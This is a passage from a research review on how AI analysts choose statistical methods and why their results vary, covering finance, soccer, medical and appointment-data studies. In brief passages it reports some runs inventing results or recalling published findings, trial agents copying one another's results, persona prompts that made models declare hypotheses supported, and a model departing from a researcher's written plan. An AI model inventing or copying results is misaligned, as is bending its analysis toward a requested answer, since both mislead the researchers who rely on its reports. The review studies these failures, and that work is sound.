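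Huang and colleagues also tried a second method, which removes all paths with a given option and tests how different the two groups still are. Its ranking for market efficiency is less reliable than the one from the quantile regressions. It ranks keeping expiry weeks as the most important decision, because removing the paths that do so lowers the Anderson–Darling statistic from 107.1 to 3.5. The statistic falls this far because 157 of the 158 AI runs kept those weeks, which leaves only one AI run for the comparison.

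A more serious limitation is that the recomputed estimates differ greatly from the reported ones. For market efficiency, the AI and human medians are 8.3 points apart after recomputation (3.5% and −4.8%), compared with 0.9 points in the reported estimates. For the spread that clients paid, the AI median was 0.9 points below the human median in the reported estimates but is 2.1 points above it in the recomputed ones. Menkveld and colleagues had already found that recomputed estimates predict the human teams' reported estimates poorly. The attribution therefore explains why the listed paths lead to different results, but only part of why the reported results differed.

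For the hypothesis about market orders, for example, the IQR of the AI estimates falls from 4.1 to 0.0 after recomputation, while the human IQR is 1.3. The large spread in the AI results must therefore come from something the list of forks doesn't include.

### A narrow default can be the better one

GPT-5.2 never used relative changes, and Huang and colleagues point out that this protected it from a known bias. Suppose a measure alternates daily between 1 and 2, with no trend. Its daily changes alternate between +100% and −50%, so they average +25%. Multiplied by 250 trading days, that is an increase of 6,250% a year. A straight line fitted to the same values is almost flat, and the logarithmic changes cancel out. If the measure records inefficiency, the relative-change model would show an enormous fall in efficiency even though there was no trend.

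The real data show the same problem. For market efficiency, Menkveld and colleagues found that recomputed estimates using relative changes had a median of −23,000% a year with daily values, −200% with monthly values and −4.56% with yearly values. The other two models gave no such discrepancies. A tenth of the human teams' recomputed estimates were below −13,000%, while the lowest AI estimate was −7%. In a short summary of *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) calls the AI estimates' lack of extreme negative values a "benevolent" type of AI error.

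Huang and colleagues attribute the bias to *Jensen's inequality*, according to which adding up average daily changes understates the change over a year. But for clients' share of volume, daily relative changes produced estimates that were much too high. A simpler explanation, suggested by the example above, is that random fluctuations inflate the average percentage change of any positive measure. Whether the result looks like a rise or a fall then depends on what the measure represents.

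In practice, the benefit was smaller than the recomputed estimates imply. Only a tenth of the teams reported a change in efficiency below −23.7%, so most of those whose listed path leads to −10,000% or less must have done something to avoid such a result. Huang and colleagues suggest that teams may have adjusted their treatment of outliers to remove extreme estimates. The human teams could recognize an absurd result and change their method, whereas GPT-5.2 had no chance to revise and needed a method that worked the first time.

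The trend-stationary model is not always the better choice either. If a measure drifts randomly instead of fluctuating around a line, a regression on time will often find a significant trend that isn't there. All 158 AI runs would make this mistake because they default to the same method, while some human teams would avoid it by using a different one.

### Limits of the comparison

All the models in the study came from OpenAI. As a check, Huang and colleagues also ran three older ones (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1) on market efficiency, for a total of 620 runs including those of GPT-5.2. In slides for a June 2026 conference, they describe the results as a shared empirical style. The runs were similar in data cleaning, as none treated outliers and only one removed opening and closing periods. They varied more in the trend model. Of the 462 runs by the three older models, 62% used the trend-stationary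 model and 37% used relative changes, which gives an effective number of 1.9, close to the human teams' 2.1. The published figures combine these three models, so each may have had a strong preference of its own, but they did not all share GPT-5.2's.

Models from other companies may also have different defaults. On a similar task in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 87% of agents running on Anthropic's Sonnet measured efficiency by autocorrelation, compared with 29% of those running on GPT-5.2.

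O'Donovan (2026), in a discussion of *AI "Errors"* at the same conference, objected that the study compares repeated runs of one model with many different people. A closer human equivalent would be one researcher repeating the same analysis many times without remembering earlier attempts. Like the comparisons of research ideas, the study therefore doesn't show whether the model is narrower than an individual researcher.

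The researchers also recorded human and AI choices differently. After the experiment, the human teams filled out a questionnaire, picking the listed option closest to what they had done. Their average rating of the fit was 4.0 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the hypothesis. GPT-5.2 identified the choices in the AI runs by reading the code. The teams may have misremembered their choices or described them generously, and GPT-5.2 may have misread some of the code. Huang and colleagues give no error rate for GPT-5.2's classifications. Misreadings are unlikely to explain a split of 58% to 0%, but they could affect the smaller differences.

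The task may have produced some of the defaults. People usually decide how to treat outliers after looking at the data, which GPT-5.2 could not do. The coding requirements in its prompt included processing the files and computing the metrics month by month, which may have discouraged daily values. The human teams had to write a short paper and justify their methods, while the model only had to deliver a working program. O'Donovan asks whether the narrow choices are a problem with the model or with the prompt, which we can't tell from this experiment because it used only one prompt.

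The human teams varied in quality, so Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with only those in the top quarter for research experience, reproducible code and ratings from reviewers. These teams' median for market efficiency was −4.5%, almost the same as the −4.8% for all teams, so weak teams probably don't explain the gap between the human and AI medians. But only eight teams qualified, which is too few to tell us much about how widely estimates vary. For both hypotheses about realized spreads, these eight had a smaller IQR than the AI runs.

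The results also come from one dataset, and agents may choose more varied methods elsewhere. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared agents from Anthropic and OpenAI with 20 of the human teams that had studied immigration and social policy, and described the agents as methodologically diverse.

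## Why do AI analysts still reach different results from the same data?

GPT-5.2 took few of the available analysis paths, yet on some hypotheses its estimates were as far apart as those of the human teams. This is possible because a fork's effect on the spread depends both on how analysts split at it and on how much the answer changes. Suppose a share *p* of analysts take one option and the rest take another, and the average estimates from the two options differ by *d*. The fork then contributes

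$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

to the variance of the estimates. When every analyst takes the same option, the contribution is zero, even if the other option would have reversed the result. An even split between options that lead to estimates ten points apart contributes 25, which on its own gives a standard deviation of five points.

### Dollars or shares

*Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) repeated the design of the 164-team study with 150 AI agents and different data. The agents ran in Claude Code, a program from Anthropic that lets a model read files and write and run code. Of the 150, 100 used Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used the larger Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and quotes, over seven billion rows, for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 stock index. Unlike GPT-5.2 in the earlier comparison, the agents could explore the full data and revise their code before they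 reported results. Each worked in an isolated container because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's results.

The agents answered six questions, each about whether a feature of the market changed between 2015 and 2024. For each question, they proposed a measure and estimated its average yearly change. The table shows the results in percent per year and the fork that explained the most variance. The *quoted spread* is the gap between the best prices for buying and selling, and *price impact* is how far trading moves the price.

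| Quantity | Median | IQR | Most important fork | Variance explained | IQR within each option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.06 | 2.43 | Autocorrelation or variance ratio | 16% | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread | −6.21 | 0.43 | Trend in logarithms or in raw values | 88% | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realized spread | 4.75 | 5.28 | Weight given to each trade | 14% | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Trading volume | 5.84 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
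| Volatility | 3.08 | 0.54 | Trend in logarithms or in raw values | 21% | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact | −10.31 | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% | 1.35 to 2.59 (without six agents) |

The question on volume was only whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured it in dollars and found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6%. By the formula above, this choice of measure contributes 0.6 × 0.4 × 10.69² = 27.4 to the variance, and all the agents' other choices together add only about 1.3. Both answers are correct, because dollar volume is the number of shares times the price, and the fund's price rose so much over the decade that fewer shares changed hands for more money. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so anyone who ran a single agent would have received strong evidence for whichever direction its measure gave.

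Results on market efficiency differ because of several smaller choices combined rather than one decisive one. Among agents that used autocorrelation, some tracked its signed value and others its absolute value. If autocorrelation moves from −0.10 to −0.05, the signed value rises while the absolute value, which measures the distance from a random walk, falls. The median trend was −0.6% a year with signed values and +1.6% with absolute ones. Agents also chose between one-minute and five-minute returns. Within each combination of these two choices, the IQR was between 0.02 and 0.34 points, so agents that made the same choices got nearly the same result.

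The agents agreed when the instructions left little open to interpretation. For example, the instructions defined the quoted spread precisely, and all 150 agents found that it had narrowed. But for four of the six questions, the IQR across agents was more than three times the median agent's reported standard error, so an agent's standard error greatly understated how much another run's answer could differ.

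AI analyses of the soccer data cluster in a similar way. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), data scientists scored how strongly each of the 29 human reports supported the hypothesis on a scale from 0 to 100, and 76% scored above 50. Among AI analyses, 86% did. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the AI scores formed two tight groups, around 70 and 40. A few forks would produce this pattern, although the comparison does not identify which ones did.

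On many other choices, Gao and Xiao's agents hardly differed. All 150 estimated the change with a least-squares regression on time, and none used the relative-change model that 58% of the human teams had chosen. All used regular trading hours, and 85% left outliers alone. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that the instructions may have encouraged the regression. The task was to estimate an average change per year and test it against no change, and the instructions included an example of a yearly decline with its standard error. But they didn't require a regression, and the human teams had worked from similar wording.

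Gao and Xiao suggest that results would vary among people at least as much as among AI agents, because people would disagree on every analysis choice where the agents do, and on others as well. This does not always hold, since GPT-5.2's estimates had a larger interquartile range than the human teams' on two of the six hypotheses it tested.

### Different models, different styles

The two Claude models took the same options at very different rates.

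| Choice | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation as the measure of efficiency | 87% | 0% |
| Volume in dollars | 50% | 80% |
| Trend in logarithms for the quoted spread | 10% | 86% |
| Trend in logarithms for volatility | 31% | 88% |
| Equal weight for every trade in the realized spread | 79% | 18% |
| Price impact computed trade by trade | 47% | 74% |
| One value of each measure per day | 93% | 72% |

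Gao and Xiao call these patterns "empirical styles". Because of these styles, a researcher who asks Opus about market efficiency will get a variance ratio every time and may never learn that autocorrelation was an option. The distributions of the two models' estimates differed significantly on all six questions.

To check whether the results were specific to Anthropic's models, the researchers gave the same task to 36 agents in OpenAI's Codex, of which 35 finished. *When AI Analysts Disagree*, the later report on the experiment, shows that the two groups' medians almost matched on the quoted spread (−6.2% for both) and on volatility (2.9% and 3.1%). On volume, 34 of the 35 Codex agents counted shares, and the IQR was only 1.7 points. The one agent that used dollars found a rise of 5.8%, so the choice between shares and dollars mattered as much as before. The IQR didn't reflect this because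 it ignores any option that fewer than a quarter of analysts take. A researcher who had run only Codex would have seen near-unanimous evidence that volume declined.

A model's style of analysis may not carry over from one task to another. GPT-5.2 measured efficiency by the variance ratio in 71% of its runs on the European futures data. But 25 of the 35 Codex agents, which ran on coding versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3, used autocorrelation. The model versions, data, instructions and data access all differed, and any of these differences could explain the change.

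### Peer review and good examples

Gao and Xiao also gave their agents the same kinds of feedback that had brought the 164 human teams closer together. Two AI reviewers, one on each Claude model, first rated and commented on every report. In response, 42% of the agents changed a measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a point a year, but no question's IQR changed by more than 11%. Over all six questions, 28% of estimates moved toward the median and 36% moved away from it. The revisions had no common direction because reviewers raised different points with different agents.

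Next, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised again. This had large effects but did not always make the results more similar.

| Quantity | IQR at first | IQR after review | IQR after the five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
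| Volatility | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

For price impact, four of the five examples used the trade-by-trade measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used the main alternative switched to it. For market efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, which the examples used. This switch created a new difference in method, because some agents measured the ratio's signed distance from 1 and others its absolute distance, which gave trends of about +5.5% and −0.02% respectively. Gao and Xiao's headline figure, a fall of 80 to 99% in the IQR, applies only to groups of agents whose estimates converged, and the membership of those groups changed between stages.

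Two of the five examples measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one in number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had started with dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had started with shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao call this a near-random shuffle, but if the final choice had been unrelated to the first, about 41% of agents would have ended with their original measure, and only 9% did. The agents seem to have treated the request for a revised version as a reason to do something different. A control group that revised without comments or examples would have shown how much of the switching the request alone caused.

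The choice of examples may also have been biased. The AI reviewers gave higher ratings to reports that used the more common measure of volume, so the five best-rated reports partly reflected the reviewers' preferences. Agreement that arises this way is not evidence that the agents found a better method.

### Asking for a particular answer

In the pilot, all agents had the same instructions. Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions using five *personas*, short prompts that give a model a role or a prior belief. One persona was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The other two asked the analyst to look for supporting results, one within conventional practice and the other with hardly any restraint. The analysts ran on two Claude models and two Qwen models from Alibaba.

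The three datasets were the soccer data, a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running American election survey. The analysts used the trial to test whether the assistance made tasks take longer, and the survey to test whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely. Fixing the quantity to estimate removed choices like the one between dollars and shares, but estimates for the election survey still ranged from negative to positive. The analysts differed in how many control variables they included, which regression they ran, how they computed standard errors, and how they combined election years.

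Some early runs invented results or recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data, so a separate AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full record of every run, including code and output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The table shows the percentage that failed.

| Model | Doubts the hypothesis | Neutral | Believes the hypothesis | Seeks support | Seeks support strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
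| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |

Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rates under the first three personas. It may be the best analyst of the four, or it may have favored its own work when auditing it. An auditor from another company would help distinguish these explanations.

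The share of analyses that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the persona that sought support most strongly than under the doubting persona, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial. Belief alone had much less influence, as the results of the doubting and believing personas differed only modestly. The audit removed many of the most aggressive analyses and narrowed the gap between the extremes without closing it. Part of the narrowing may be a selection effect, because when 84% of the runs in a group fail the audit, those that pass are probably the ones the persona affected least.

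These figures count verdicts, which can change even when the estimates don't. For the election survey, the personas' *p*-values differed little despite the 34-point gap. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* reports a clearer example on the immigration question, with 20 runs of Claude Code per prompt. Explicitly asking for supportive findings raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis from 10% to 90%, while the distribution of estimates stayed almost the same. Runs given that request tended to leave out the rule for turning many estimates into one verdict.

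### Opposing beliefs over ten rounds

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief can have a larger effect when an agent has many chances to act on it. They studied the effects of immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body weight. For each of these four questions, they wrote two personas with opposing beliefs and ran 20 agents with each, using Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In both personas, they told the agent to analyze the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result.

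Each agent worked in ten rounds. In every round it designed and fitted ten statistical models, with all its earlier results available, and at the end it chose one of the 100 models to report. If $G_k$ is the difference between the two personas' average estimates in round *k*, the final difference breaks down as

$$G_{\text{final}} = G_1 + (G_{10} - G_1) + (G_{\text{final}} - G_{10})$$

The second term is the effect of exploration, and the third is the effect of selecting one model to report. $G_1$ was close to zero on all four questions. The difference then grew over the rounds, and selecting a model increased it further.

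For immigration, the final difference was 0.020, meaning that the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Among 42 human teams that had studied the same question, opposing camps differed by 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human difference (from unrounded figures). The comparison is loose because Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed the hypothesis, which isn't quite the same as being for or against immigration. The AI groups differed far more than the human camps in statistical significance, with a gap in the *Z*-statistic (an estimate divided by its standard error) of 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the humans.

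The difference remained even when the data contained no real effect. The researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any true link to attitudes, and still found a difference of 0.008. The difference also persisted in Codex and when all agents had to estimate the same quantity.

The records show where the groups' analyses diverged. The most influential choice was whether to measure immigration as a *stock*, the share of residents born abroad, or as a *flow*, the rate of migration into the country. Models with stocks mostly gave negative effects, while models with flows were more likely to give positive ones. The odds that an agent used flows were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration persona. The personas also changed how agents interpreted the same result. When a simple regression gave two agents nearly identical negative estimates, the anti-immigration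 agent took them as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting them and added controls for country. Across all the logged models, such controls made a positive effect slightly less likely, so they weren't an easy way to get the answer its persona favored, but the agent did keep searching after an unwelcome result.

The agents also reported results well short of the most extreme ones available. The middle 95% of effects among the logged models that passed review spanned about 0.040, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.010 if the distribution is bell-shaped. The most favorable of 100 independent draws would lie about 2.5 standard deviations from the average, so two groups that each reported their best result would have differed by about 0.05, more than twice the actual difference.

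Most of the reported analyses looked acceptable on their own. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4, passed 137 of 160. All the results above, except the shares of flows and stocks, come from those 137 or, in the tests with altered data and settings, from runs that passed the same review. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also reviewed 40 of the analyses, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). This figure is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, because the average reviewer passed 69%, and if three reviewers passed analyses at random at that rate, at least two would pass the same analysis 77% of the time. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was low, at 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also judged a structured summary, not the code. The reviews therefore support the narrower conclusion that experts who see only the final analysis can't reliably identify one that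 came from a one-sided search.

In the first round, before they see any results, agents with opposing beliefs propose statistical models that lead, on average, to nearly the same answer. This suggests that beliefs have little effect on a language model's default choices of analysis. If so, giving agents a range of opinions would add little variety to a study in which each agent runs a single analysis. It would also help explain why beliefs alone had only a modest effect for Bertran and colleagues, whose analysts did not have to fit 100 models and choose one.

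Caution is warranted because the first round partly reflects the prompt, which told agents to vary seven kinds of choice in every round and named several types of regression to try. Balaji and colleagues point out that this gave the agents a more prescribed set of options than the general instructions in Bertran and colleagues' study. Averages can also be equal when the methods are not.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found no such drift on the same immigration question. Prompting agents with an anti-immigration belief changed which methods they used, but not their average estimates or verdicts. These agents were newer (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5), and they drew a verdict from all their estimates instead of choosing one to report. Miao and colleagues also reminded their agents of their perspective at the start of every round. An experiment that separately varied the number of rounds, the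 reminders and the choice of a final estimate could show which matters most.

### Within one model, between models and between prompts

Much of the variation appears between identical runs. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a routine task using twelve years of data on public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. The models had to identify reappointments and then test whether departments with more appointments had a higher reappointment rate. Cui and Alexander ran each setting ten times, for 480 runs in total. Even at temperature zero, repeated runs of some models gave different results.

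The estimates again formed clusters, and Cui and Alexander traced the differences to data preparation. Runs differed in how they sorted records with the same date, and that order determines which record counts as a person's first appointment. They also differed in whether they kept records with no organization name. Few researchers would mention such choices in a paper. The slopes varied in sign and size, but most were not statistically significant, so many of these runs would still have led to the same conclusion.

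In a rough comparison using Gao and Xiao's data, the choice between Sonnet and Opus explained 45% of the variance for the quoted spread, but only 13% for market efficiency, 9% for volume, 7% for price impact and 2% for the realized spread. *When AI Analysts Disagree* attributes much of the variation to differences between models, but these figures support that only for the quoted spread, on which all the agents broadly agreed anyway. On volume, Sonnet agents with identical instructions split evenly between measuring it in dollars and in shares. Running one model repeatedly would have revealed that disagreement, but running only Opus, however many times, would not have revealed the autocorrelation results.

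AI models can also differ just as sharply in the statistical methods they choose. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Codex used ordinary least-squares regression in 95% of its runs on the immigration question and never used logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes. Claude Code used each method in 70% of its runs. It also fitted about 53 statistical models per run, while Codex fitted 18.

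Prompts have a different kind of influence, because they determine which choices are left to the analyst. Asking about "the number of shares traded per day" would have removed 95% of the variance in the volume estimates. Bertran and colleagues tested a more detailed prompt, which gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them deviate where they saw good reason. The analysts still had to make any choices the team had left unstated, but their estimates clustered around the team's result.

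## Which analytic defaults recur in other fields and in machine-learning experiments?

On the finance task, GPT-5.2 used the same trend model in every run and never treated outliers. Studies in other fields have found similar defaults at every stage of an analysis, from data cleaning to the write-up. Several of them tested only one or two models, though, and a default specific to one model may disappear when a researcher switches to another.

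### What one model's scripts contain

The broadest record of a model's choices comes from the soccer data. Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 analyses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced for Bertran and colleagues, and to scripts from 19 of the original human teams. ForkSCOPE builds its list of choices from the scripts themselves.

A language model first separates the lines of each script that carry out a decision from those that do not, such as lines that load a file. ForkSCOPE then merges decisions that do the same thing into one option. It groups two options into the same fork if a competent analyst could not use both in one script. An analyst can drop players without a skin-tone rating and also control for playing position, so these options belong to different forks. Entering skin tone as a continuous scale and splitting it into groups are alternatives, so they belong to the same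 fork.

The 223 scripts contained 3,946 decisions, which ForkSCOPE reduced to 777 options at 317 forks. A script has about 18 decisions on average, so each analysis covers only a small share of the forks. Only 18 forks appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses, and only 40 appeared in more than ten analyses. The total of 317 is probably too high, because ForkSCOPE keeps descriptions separate when it is unclear whether they match. Repeating the grouping step on identical input gave between roughly 281 and 317 forks. The 40 common forks are more reliable, because a second complete build recovered all of them.

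Balaji and colleagues classify 17 of the 18 most common forks as contested, which seems to suggest that the model has hardly any firm habits. But their effective number of options counts "never reached this fork" as an option. If a share *c* of analyses reach a fork and all of them choose the same option there, the effective number is

$$\frac{1}{c^2 + (1-c)^2}$$

For a fork that half of the analyses reach, this equals 2.0, well above the cutoff of 1.5, even if every analysis that reached it chose the same option. The cutoff is also exceeded whenever between 25% and 79% of analyses reach the fork. Counting this way is defensible, because an analyst who leaves outliers alone may write no code about them, and skipping the step is then a real choice. But the 17 forks may include some where every analysis that reached them chose the same option, so the count doesn't show how many forks are settled.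 At the 18th fork, at least 79% of all the analyses must have taken the same option.

Some of the variety in this collection also comes from the instructions. The analyses came from all five personas, including the two with a request for supporting results, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's analyses may vary less under neutral instructions.

Bertran and colleagues' preset list omitted 60% of the most common decision points. For example, some analyses switched off all software warnings, a choice the list didn't cover. The finance comparison with 164 human teams also used a preset list, so GPT-5.2 may have other defaults there that nobody has counted.

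### Data cleaning and variables

Models can repeat errors as consistently as they repeat defensible choices. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data about 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The reference values came from a published study of the same data and that study's code.

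The model worked in three modes: an ordinary chat, a coding tool and a more autonomous assistant called Cowork. In each mode, it separately proposed research questions from the data, wrote and carried out its own analysis plan for three given outcomes, and carried out a plan that the researchers had written. Each task had three independent runs in each mode, for a total of 27. Eighteen of these were analyses, and 17 of those finished.

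The first outcome was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis included 5,978 eyes. When the model wrote its own plan, seven of the nine runs included only 5,794. Wu and colleagues traced the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality, the equivalent of writing "more than" for "at least". The model could reproduce the published figure when asked, but it didn't use it to correct its code. When the researchers' plan stated the criteria, seven of eight completed runs included the correct number. The error hardly affected the median time to the outcome, which was 2.03 or 2.04 years in all conditions, so comparing the medians would not have revealed it.

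Five of the nine runs also reported the effect of starting vision per letter, although eye researchers usually report it per five letters. The runs' *hazard ratio*, which compares how quickly patients reach an outcome, was 1.075 per letter, while the published one was 1.434 per five letters. Wu and colleagues list this as a failure of clinical judgment, but the two results agree, because 1.075 to the fifth power is 1.436.

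Cui and Alexander found that, on New Brunswick data about public appointments, models from three companies departed from a human analysis mainly at the same two steps, identifying reappointments and totaling them by department and year. When a model's reappointment rate differed from the human one, it was almost always lower. The human analysis is not necessarily right.

Another error occurred only with Gemini Flash 3. When it received the task as five separate prompts, it mishandled a file path at the second step in all 40 runs. These runs covered four temperature settings, so more randomness did not help. The model completed every run when it received all the instructions at once.

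*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models from three companies five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Across runs of the same task, the models took similar types of action but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways. *When AI Analysts Disagree* cites this study to support its results, but none of the tasks was a research analysis. The order of steps can matter in an analysis. For example, a script that removes incomplete records before finding each person's first appointment may select a later one instead.

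Models have no default for some data-cleaning choices. The agents in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* also tried to reproduce a published immigration study without its code. They had to guess how the original study handled four details, including a code of 999,996 for people who did not state their income. Their guesses varied between runs, and the resulting samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents.

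Apparent preferences can also arise because some runs fit more statistical models and so have more chances to include a given measure. On the immigration question, 60% of Claude Code runs and 40% of Codex runs tried a measure based on changes in migration flows, compared with 10% of the human teams. A run counted if at least one of its models used the measure. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run, while the human teams averaged 16. If each model independently had a 2% chance of using the measure, 66% of runs with 53 models would include it, compared with 28% of teams with 16. Much of the gap could therefore arise without any difference in preference.

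### Statistical models

All nine plans that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the eye data chose the same two core methods. *Kaplan–Meier curves* estimate what share of patients have reached an outcome by a given time, and *Cox regression* estimates how patients' characteristics affect how quickly they reach it. Both are standard, and the published study used them too. More strikingly, all nine plans also proposed the same two extensions, one to account for patients who stop treatment and one to reduce bias in the choice of starting point.

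The model's code did not always follow the plan. The researchers supplied a plan that left the number of injections out of the Cox regression and explained why, but the model included it in all eight completed runs. In four of them the hazard ratio for starting vision fell to between 1.22 and 1.26, while in the other four it stayed close to the published 1.434, presumably because of other differences in the code.

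Models from different companies can each give consistent results across runs and still disagree with one another. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude selected genes whose activity differed between groups of samples. In one test, each model selected the same genes on every run. In another, the overlap with the genes selected by DESeq2, a standard statistical program, was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.74 for ChatGPT and zero for Claude.

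The clearest evidence of a harmful default shared by models from different companies comes from simulated data, where the right answer is known. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) created records in which hospital mergers raise prices in three of six departments, and the increases build up over 5 to 24 months. They also made a version with stores instead of hospitals. Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI produced 2,160 analyses.

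The more capable models were more likely to include *fixed effects*, which remove constant differences between hospitals. But few analyses overall allowed for a delayed effect. A sound regression that averages over the whole period after the merger gives a price rise of 1.8%, while the true average rise by the end of the period was about 4.2%.

The question may have encouraged this omission because it only asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, and a single average is a reasonable answer to that. GPT-5.2 also identified the methods from the models' written responses, so it would have missed a delay that a model tested but did not mention.

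Allen and Peterson also varied the wording, and in some runs asked the models to show that prices had not risen. The models that were most accurate under neutral wording often lowered their estimates the most. The measure could explain part of this pattern, since a model that finds no effect under neutral wording has nothing to lower and scores as perfectly stable.

### Inference and reporting

None of the 17 completed analyses of the eye data tested the main assumption of Cox regression, that the hazard ratio stays constant over time. That assumption failed for several variables. If the runs are treated as independent, the model could still test the assumption as often as 16% of the time, because at that rate all 17 runs would omit the test about 5% of the time. When a later prompt asked for such checks, the model ran them in 17 of 18 runs. The model also did not account for similarities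 between eyes from the same patient, but neither did the published code, so researchers can make this omission too.

Choices at this stage can affect whether an analyst declares the hypothesis supported. Balaji and colleagues estimated how much each choice helped predict this verdict in the soccer analyses. Together, the choices explained 49% of the variance in verdicts, and the method for computing standard errors contributed the most, about 11 percentage points. On held-out analyses, the choices explained 29% of the variance in verdicts but only 8% of the variance in the log odds ratio.

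These figures don't show that the method for standard errors caused the verdicts. The personas that sought support told the model to prefer methods that strengthen the evidence, and they also made the model more likely to declare the hypothesis supported. The persona could therefore account for part of the association.

Balaji and colleagues matched code with written reports and found that 7 to 9% of decisions, or between one and two per analysis, appeared only in the code. That figure is uncertain, since it roughly doubled in one comparison when Sonnet replaced Opus as the model that did the matching. In a separate check that relied on the AI reports alone, they missed about 36% of decisions. This share is probably higher because many sentences are too vague to identify a decision unless the reader already knows the code. When reports did mention a decision, they agreed with the code 92%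 of the time for AI reports and 85% for human ones.

Reporting errors in the eye study were less repetitive than coding errors. Two of the 17 written summaries had clinically important errors in their conclusions. One claimed that a drug was superior when the published analysis had found no difference, and the other reversed the direction of an effect.

### Machine-learning code

Within a project, a language model may make the same coding choice almost every time. In *LLM-Driven Performance-Space Augmentation for Meta-Learning-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a language model wrote 484 Python programs that generate artificial datasets for comparing learning algorithms. All 484 used the older of two random-number tools in NumPy, a widely used Python library. The prompt required repeatable output, but both tools can do this with a fixed seed, so the requirement doesn't fully explain the choice.

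In 88% of the programs, the model wrapped the evaluation step in code that catches errors and lets the program continue. This makes sense when a program tries many settings, but it could drop failed trials from an experiment without anyone noticing. In 72% of the programs, the model wrote a helper function and called it for each setting in a grid. The prompt asked for small grids, so part of this uniformity comes from the instructions.

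Experimenters also use language models to judge results, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek judged whether 2,737 automated security warnings were real. All four misjudged 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of these shared errors came from one repository whose code looks exploitable, so its official labels may be wrong. Without that repository, all four misjudged 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected. This remaining excess doesn't prove that the models reason in similar ways, because some warnings are harder than others and people would probably share errors on them too.

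None of these studies counted how often models choose particular train-test splits, training settings, baselines, metrics or judge models. Nor did any measure defaults in alignment experiments, such as tests of whether a model deceives its users. Rates from finance or medicine are a poor substitute, because the preferred measure of market efficiency differed even between finance studies.

The table lists the habits with the clearest evidence, including those from finance. The first three appeared in models from at least two companies. The others come from one model or one project.

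| Seen in | Default or repeated error | Evidence | Share | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies | Leaving outliers alone | Huang and colleagues; Gao and Xiao | 100% of 158 runs; 85% of 150 | GPT-5.2; Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Several companies | Estimating a trend by regression on time | Huang and colleagues; Gao and Xiao | 100% of 158 runs; 100% of 150 (but 62% of 462 runs by older OpenAI models) | GPT-5.2, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1; Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
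| Several companies | Ignoring delayed effects | Allen and Peterson | Delays rarely modeled | 14 models from four companies |
| One model | Ordinary least-squares regression, never logistic | *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | 95% of 20 runs used least squares, none logistic | GPT-5.5 in Codex; Claude Opus 4.7 used both |
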